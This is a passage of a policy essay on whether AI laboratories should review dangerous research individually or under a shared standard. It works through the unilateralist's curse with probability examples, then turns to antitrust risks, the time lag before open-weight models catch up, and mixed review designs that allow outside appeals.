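2. **Several organisations will often hold the same result.** This happened with GPT-2, and may have happened again when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI separately found cryptographic weaknesses.
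3. **One release is enough, and nobody can reverse it.** This is clearest for model weights. For models with dangerous abilities, the UK's AI Security Institute calls the resulting risk of misuse irreversible in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*
4. **Organisations will judge the same result differently.** The US biosecurity board split over a manuscript that all its members had read, and ethics reviewers at NeurIPS sometimes disagreed about whether a paper had any problem at all.
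5. **The organisations that matter would follow a common rule, and it would improve their decisions.** This is the weakest premise. Authors could ignore the cryptographers' scheme, and the students who copied GPT-2 had agreed to nothing.

Respondents to the 2019 poll favoured common norms, but that does not support the last premise, because people can want a rule that others will not follow.

### The unilateralist's curse

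When several organisations hold the same dangerous result and each decides alone whether to publish, the one most optimistic about publishing determines the outcome for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, it arises even though every organisation wants only the common good and overestimates the value of publishing as often as it underestimates it.

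Suppose *N* laboratories hold a result that would do net harm. Each estimates the value of publishing it, with some random error, and publishes if the estimate is positive. If each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging the result safe, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one publishes is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If each of five laboratories independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is 41% (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>). With two laboratories, the number that announced the cryptographic weaknesses, the chance would be 19%.

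If the five laboratories hold a vote and follow the majority, the result gets out only when at least three of them are wrong:

10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.9%

Laboratories can also make the opposite mistake and hold back safe work. The next table assumes that each laboratory judges a safe result dangerous 10% of the time.

| Who decides | Dangerous result gets out | Safe result stays secret |
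|---|---|---|
| Each laboratory for itself | 41% | 0.001% |
| One laboratory for all five | 10% | 10% |
| A majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any laboratory can veto release | 0.001% | 41% |

A veto blocks safe work exactly as often as separate decisions release dangerous work. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution.

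Putting one body in charge is not necessarily an improvement. Suppose the five laboratories all hold the same 1,000 results, of which 20 are dangerous, and that publishing a safe result does 1 unit of good while publishing a dangerous one does 10 units of harm. If the laboratories decided separately, the total loss, counting both harm done and good forgone, would be about 82 units, nearly all of it from dangerous results that get out. With a single body that judged no better than one laboratory, the loss would be 118 units, because the body would also hide 98 safe results. It would do better than separate decisions only if a dangerous publication did more than about 16 times as much harm as a safe one did good. With the majority vote, the loss would be about 10 units.

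#### When the errors are shared

The vote does so well because the laboratories make different mistakes. If they all used the same checklist, which left out a certain kind of danger, and this made them all err together 10% of the time, the vote would also err 10% of the time.

Separate decisions would then also release the dangerous result 10% of the time, rather than 41%. Shared criteria can therefore weaken the curse even if each laboratory still decides for itself, but they remove most of the advantage of voting. A panel that votes should include people who were trained differently and look for different problems.

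#### Voting without telling everyone

Five laboratories can't vote on a result until all of them know about it. A company that has found a way to attack widely used cryptography may not want to explain it to four competitors. Bostrom and colleagues note that sharing the information may itself be the step in dispute.

They describe ways laboratories could coordinate without meeting. A laboratory could ask how it would judge the result if it knew that everyone else who had it wanted to keep it secret, and raise its standard for publishing accordingly. For five laboratories to bring their combined risk back to 10%, each would have to cut its own error rate from 10% to about 2%. A laboratory could also publish only if it believed that most of the others with the result would vote to do so. Both methods require the laboratory to guess who else has the result.

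Holders could also defer to a norm even if they privately disagree with it, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Connor Leahy came close to this when he withheld his copy of GPT-2.

#### Has acting alone done more good than harm?

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their advice. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against restraining people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember, and that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons, in which case the curse pushed them in a useful direction.

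The objection is convincing for information about how an institution behaves. For example, the public learned that Google had softened its researchers' papers because staff disclosed it. The objection is less convincing for a working method of attack, because publishing one does not hold anyone to account. A shared standard could reflect this difference by forbidding organisations to keep their review rules secret, even when they withhold the research.

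### Competition and legitimacy

A laboratory that withholds a result on its own loses the credit to any rival that publishes first, which makes caution hard to keep up. In 2019, OpenAI and the Grover team both stopped withholding their models, partly because of releases by other groups. If every laboratory followed the same rule, a careful one would lose less by waiting.

According to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*, senior employees of several leading laboratories acknowledged this pressure in a statement they signed in July 2026, which said that competition discourages any one company from slowing down alone. The statement was about developing AI rather than publishing research, but the incentive is similar.

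Competitors can also use common rules against each other. The French company Mistral has accused some established companies of pushing for regulation that favours them. A review standard could quite easily favour large companies, for example by requiring a team of specialists that only they can afford. The standard would be safer if universities, smaller companies and scientific societies helped write it.

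The argument from legitimacy concerns people who have no say in a laboratory's review. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it might be morally better to count the views of everyone an action would affect, not only those able to take it. In their example, two of the three parties able to act are in favour, but almost all of the millions of people affected are against. Bird flu is the nearest real example, since the WHO meeting gave affected countries a say in the discussion.

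Whittlestone and Ovadya thought that well-established institutions for making these decisions could also reduce the concern that secrecy concentrates power. How much they reduce it depends on who runs them, as the NSA's role in the cryptographers' appeal committee showed.

### The case for separate rules

The main reasons for letting companies review their own research are that they know the work and can act quickly. These reasons also apply to universities and institutes. The Partnership on AI considered informal review by researchers' own institutions less burdensome and more flexible than review by a formal ethics board, but less rigorous.

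However, someone can know how a model works without knowing what criminals would do with it. Whittlestone and Ovadya recommended studying possible misuse with specialists from outside AI, such as misinformation experts. A laboratory can do this under its own rules, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

Speed mostly matters when a laboratory wants to withhold something. Publication can usually wait a few weeks, except when attackers are already using a flaw and people need a warning.

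Separate rules also let organisations experiment while nobody knows which rule works. NeurIPS replaced its 2020 impact statement with a checklist after a year, and other conferences copied the parts they liked. If the whole field had adopted the 2020 statement as a binding standard, many more people would have had to agree to change it.

These experiments help others only if organisations report what happened, as Whittlestone and Ovadya asked them to. NeurIPS has done so, even when the figures showed that its reviewers were inconsistent, but companies rarely have.

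A single body is risky because its mistakes apply to everyone. When OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 to itself, EleutherAI could decide differently and build an open alternative for researchers. A single body could have stopped both organisations from releasing weights. In the five-laboratory example, a safe result stays hidden in only one in 100,000 cases when the laboratories decide separately, compared with one in ten under a single body.

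A single body is also an obvious target for anyone who wants influence over the field. A government might use it to protect intelligence methods, and a company might use it to delay a competitor. Even when nobody has bad intentions, a change in central policy affects everyone at once, as American biologists found in 2025.

### Competition law

A company that withholds its own research runs little risk under competition law, but companies that agree to withhold research together might be breaking it. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading AI companies to slow development of their most capable models. He suggested that the US government could grant a narrow waiver from antitrust law for certain safety discussions. Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

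Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued all four companies. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they built their complaint from the companies' own public statements. They accept that any one company may decide on its own to slow down, and object only to competitors agreeing to do so.

The lawsuit is about the pace of development, but an agreement to hold back research could face a similar objection. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could see a joint slowdown as a restriction of output or innovation. An existing law that protects cooperative research would only partly shield such an agreement.

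Current and former American officials doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put it to a group of contributors.

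The nearest precedent is a 2014 statement in which the two American antitrust agencies said companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. The statement did not extend this to sensitive commercial information such as prices, output and strategic plans. Mondaq considers it a useful model for sharing information about vulnerabilities, but notes that it may not cover the timing of releases.

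Some parts of a shared standard therefore look safer than others. Companies could probably agree on a list of risk factors or warn each other about a flaw. Agreeing not to publish before a certain date would be riskier. A rule set by a conference or journal is probably safer too, since the organisers do not sell competing AI models.

The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on reducing emissions but also agreed not to go beyond what the law required, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. AI companies could face similar trouble if they agreed to do no more than their shared standard required, so they should make the standard a minimum and leave each company free to be more careful.

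### How long a delay can last

Even a lawful agreement covers only the organisations that join. Bostrom and colleagues point out that national laws can shift the unilateralist's curse from laboratories to countries, because the country that judges an activity most favourably is the most likely to allow it. The US government's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models also left out open-source models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

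A delay ends when the first capable outsider publishes, even if everyone else withholds the result. Suppose four outside groups each have an independent 50% chance of reproducing a result within a year and would publish it. The chance that at least one publishes within the year is then 94%. Persuading two of them to join the standard would lower that chance only to 75%.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough idea of how soon outsiders will have the necessary tools. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each major open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

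The gap appears to be wider in cybersecurity, which is closer to the kind of research a laboratory might withhold. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap of four months in general ability as of May 2026, but six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October. AISI tested models released up to June 2026 and found a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare.

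The estimates also depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public, and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers may prepare their models for public tests, so the longer figure may be a better guide to how far behind open models would be on a new problem.

These figures compare models that people can already use, so a laboratory that makes a discovery with an unreleased model has extra time. If it plans to release that model in two months, and open models trail by six and a half months, outsiders might have a comparable model after eight and a half months. Counting from the joint statement of 5 December 2026, that is August 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to have protected their own systems by then, but the deadlines for US federal agencies are years later.

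Having a comparable model does not guarantee that an outsider will find the same weaknesses. They still have to choose the right target and pay for the computing, and the largest open models need a lot of it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, listed 64 or more specialised processors for running Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series. These obstacles would stop many criminals, but not a government. A government might also use a weakness without publishing it, and the companies would then keep the weakness secret even though the government already knew about it.

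Publishing a security fix can also reveal the flaw it repairs. In October, Epoch AI reported that an open Chinese model, GLM-5.3, had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore have less time than before to install a fix once it is published.

A shared standard could lengthen the delay by including more of the groups that are close behind, and make better use of it, for example by arranging in advance who warns software makers. But it cannot make the delay last as long as the slowest defender needs.

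### Mixed designs

An arrangement can share some parts of review and leave others to each organisation. A design that keeps decisions local but allows an outside appeal might work like this:

1. Organisations agree on a public list of features that require review, such as the ability to break cryptography in use.
2. Each organisation reviews its own work and can withhold it immediately.
3. To publish something on the list, it needs the agreement of one outside reviewer.
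4. If it withholds something, it announces the general subject and a date for reconsidering. The authors or outside researchers can appeal to a panel that reads the work in confidence.

The design treats publishing and withholding differently because an appeal can release a withheld paper a month late but cannot recall a published one.

Suppose each laboratory in the five-laboratory example consults a different outside reviewer, who also errs 10% of the time, independently of everyone else. The chance that a dangerous result gets out falls from 41% to 4.9%, and a safe result stays secret only about 0.02% of the time. If all five consult the same reviewer, the chance of a dangerous release is slightly lower, at 4.1%, but a safe result stays secret 10% of the time. A pool of reviewers therefore works better than a single board. Consulting a reviewer also reveals a laboratory's result to only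 one outsider, whereas a vote would reveal it to four competitors.

Real reviewers would be less independent than this. The cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's lattice papers were mostly colleagues who had recently attended the same workshop. In a small field it may be impossible to find five qualified people who don't influence one another.

The design would have helped in several of the cases. Google's authors could have appealed when reviewers cut the legal discussion from their paper, because the list of dangers would not have included embarrassing the company. The Grover team could have asked a panel whether OpenAI had good reason to limit access to GPT-2. In December 2026 a panel could have judged whether naming the affected algorithms was too risky, and told the public that an independent body had reviewed the question.

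A shared standard would not have stopped the Brown University students, who belonged to no agreement. Google could have, because they used its computers. A standard that included the suppliers of computing power would constrain some researchers who had not joined it, but it would also give those suppliers power over research that competes with their own.

Leaving decisions to each organisation also suits competition law. Mondaq advises companies that cooperate on safety to keep deciding independently, and under this design they make no agreements about what to publish or when.

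The appeal is the hardest part to set up. Somebody has to pay for the panel, choose its members and protect the secrets it reads. Members may worry about losing the work if the laboratories pay them, while a government that funds the panel may expect to see the results. Companies would find an advisory panel easier to accept, and ignoring its published rulings would still be embarrassing. Another idea, taken from the American biology policy of 2026, is to audit a sample of the cases that researchers reported as harmless. Without such a check, a laboratory could avoid the outside reviewer by deciding that its work was not on the list.

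Six AI companies have already accepted a mixed design for the safety of their models. The White House Accord, which they signed in September 2026, is voluntary and combines internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

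CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have since agreed to each form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding.

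None of these milestones concerns the publication of research. But according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), when OpenAI and Anthropic issued their statement on cryptography, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that companies must act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". The companies could extend the accord to publication by writing down their criteria for withholding research and letting the auditors check compliance. They would still need a way for outsiders to appeal, and the auditors would still work for the companies they audit.
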